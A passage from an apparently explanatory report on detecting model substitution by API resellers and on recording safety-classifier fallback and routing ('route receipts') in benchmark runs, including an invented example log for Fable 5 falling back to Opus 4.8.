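The 61% false-positive rate is a serious weakness when testing commercial services, where reasoning effort often varies. Suppose a tester checks 100 endpoints, of which 10 use the wrong model and 20 use the right model at a different effort level. The test would flag about 8 of the 10 and 12 of the 20, so most of these flags would be wrong. The test also estimated that 53% of answers came from another model when the true share was 100%. That comparison used only three models, and more distinctive ones may be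 easier to tell apart.

*KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. Tested on 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the correct model. But 16 checks are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. A test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have about a one-in-20 chance of raising no false alarms in 16 checks.

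A tester using *KBF* needs access to the official API for comparison, so the method is suitable for checking resellers but of little use when the official provider itself switches models.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate the share of requests that a reseller sends elsewhere, using 16 models from ten families. This share is close to the flag rate that an evaluator needs, but it applies only to the prompts in the audit. The rate on other prompts will be similar if a reseller substitutes at random, but may differ if a safety system reacts to a prompt's subject.

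Customers of resellers have good reason to check which model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found widespread model substitution among the unofficial APIs it examined. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 at the full price appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The paper recommends testing an API in at least three separate sessions and flagging it if the standard deviation of its accuracy exceeds 5%.

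That threshold works only with a reasonably large test. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 50 questions would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points through luck alone. The check could also miss a provider that always uses the same wrong model, because its scores would be stable.

Fable 5's safety fallback could be stable in the same way, and most of these audits would fail to detect it. Wikipedia passages like those Gao and colleagues used would rarely trigger a biology or cybersecurity classifier. An auditor could correctly conclude that an API was serving Fable 5 on those prompts, even though Opus 4.8 would answer nearly every question in a virology benchmark.

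The evaluator could run the audit on the virology questions instead, but would need trusted answers from Fable 5, which the classifiers block. Opus 4.8 is available separately, so the evaluator could test whether the system's answers match that model's. This might confirm a suspected fallback across a batch of questions, but reliably identifying which model produced each answer would require a log.

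### Route receipts

Schmalbach proposes that providers attach a standard record, called a route receipt, to each answer. The receipt would show how the system handled the request without revealing the model's private reasoning or the router's exact rules. He surveyed eight platforms in April 2026 and found that all exposed some relevant information, but none provided a complete record that customers could take elsewhere.

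Every receipt would include the time, a request number, and whether the requested model name was fixed, an alias that can change, or a router. It would also record any fallback or safety intervention, the type of region that processed the request, and whether the answer was complete. If the provider withheld a detail, the receipt would have to list the missing field and the reason.

Schmalbach illustrates the benefit of a receipt with a hypothetical legal company whose contract summaries begin to omit important exceptions. The company had tested a March version of the model, but it later used a name that pointed to an April version. With a receipt, engineers would see this immediately and could stop looking for an outage or a fallback and test the newer version.

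The proposal makes the requested model and the model that answered optional fields, so a receipt could meet the standard without naming either. A benchmark evaluator would have to require both. A long task would also need a receipt for every model turn, because the basic format can record only one fallback.

The format could also accommodate a hidden safeguard if the provider marked the safety field "redacted" on every receipt, whether or not the safeguard had intervened. Users trying to get around the safeguard couldn't tell from the receipts which requests had triggered it, but evaluators would know not to assume that it hadn't intervened. This only works if the provider is honest, since the provider writes the receipts.

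Schmalbach's paper is a proposal and a survey of documentation. He didn't measure how often providers switch models or test whether receipts help people find problems faster.

Schmalbach argues that official frameworks assign responsibilities but don't show which route served a particular request. He cites the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, which treats transparency as a property of the whole system, and Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give the organisations using them enough information to interpret the output. Receipts alone would not be enough for legal compliance.

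OpenTelemetry, a technical standard for monitoring software, already covers part of this with separate fields for the requested model and the model that responded. An evaluator whose tools support it can record both without waiting for providers to adopt receipts.

### What a benchmark run has to record

Schmalbach recommends that benchmark records include the prompt, output, temperature, effort setting and available tools, and state whether the model name was fixed, whether the system allowed fallback, and whether the route changed during the run. For safety fallback, the record also needs details of the account, the harness and each flagged attempt. The table shows a record for an invented test of Fable 5.

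| Field | Invented run |
|---|---|
| Date and time | 15 July 2026, 09:10 to 13:45 UTC |
| Requested model | Claude Fable 5, under a fixed name |
| Provider and interface | Anthropic's API, without a reseller |
| Account | Ordinary access, with no safeguards lifted |
| Fallback setting | On, with Opus 4.8 as the only substitute |
| Model settings | High effort, default sampling |
| Tools | Command line, without web search |
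| Harness | Inspect, with its version number; no retries after refusals |
| Tasks | Version 1.0 of the benchmark; 50 tasks, two attempts each, in random order |
| Grading | Automatic tests, without a language model |
| Technical errors | Two timeouts; both attempts repeated, with the originals kept in the log |

The date shows which safeguards were in place, which matters because Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August. The account details distinguish an ordinary customer from one with trusted access. The recorded retry rule shows whether the harness retried flagged requests before logging a refusal.

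These details describe the run as a whole, but they don't show which model produced each result. For that, the evaluator needs a row for every attempt. Three of the 100 rows might look like this:

| Task and attempt | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Flag | Ending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 17, attempt 1 | Turns 1–42 | – | None | Complete | Pass |
| Task 17, attempt 2 | Turns 1–9 | Turns 10–38 | Cyber, turn 10 | Complete | Fail |
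| Task 23, attempt 1 | Turns 1–6 | – | Cyber, turn 7 | Refusal; Opus 4.8 overloaded | No answer |

The full log would also have the time, request number, returned model name and token count for every turn. The model name is necessary because turns that go straight to the fallback model have no handover marker. If turn 10 were the only turn with a marker in the second attempt at task 17, an evaluator who relied on markers would attribute 28 of Opus 4.8's turns to Fable 5.

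Adding up all 100 rows gives the totals:

| How the attempt ended | Attempts | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 completed it alone | 84 | 63 |
| Opus 4.8 took over | 13 | 6 |
| Refusal, with no substitute available | 3 | 0 |

Readers can use these totals to calculate a blended score of 69%, a refusals-as-failures score of 63% and an answered-only score of 75%. Flagged attempts make up 16% of the total, so the underlying model's score on this run lies between 63% and 79%. If the evaluator had published only the 69%, readers could not have calculated any of the other numbers.

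The evaluator can publish the rows without revealing any test questions, because task numbers are enough to identify the attempts in which the model changed. Anyone who tests another model on the same benchmark can then compare it with Fable 5 on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone.
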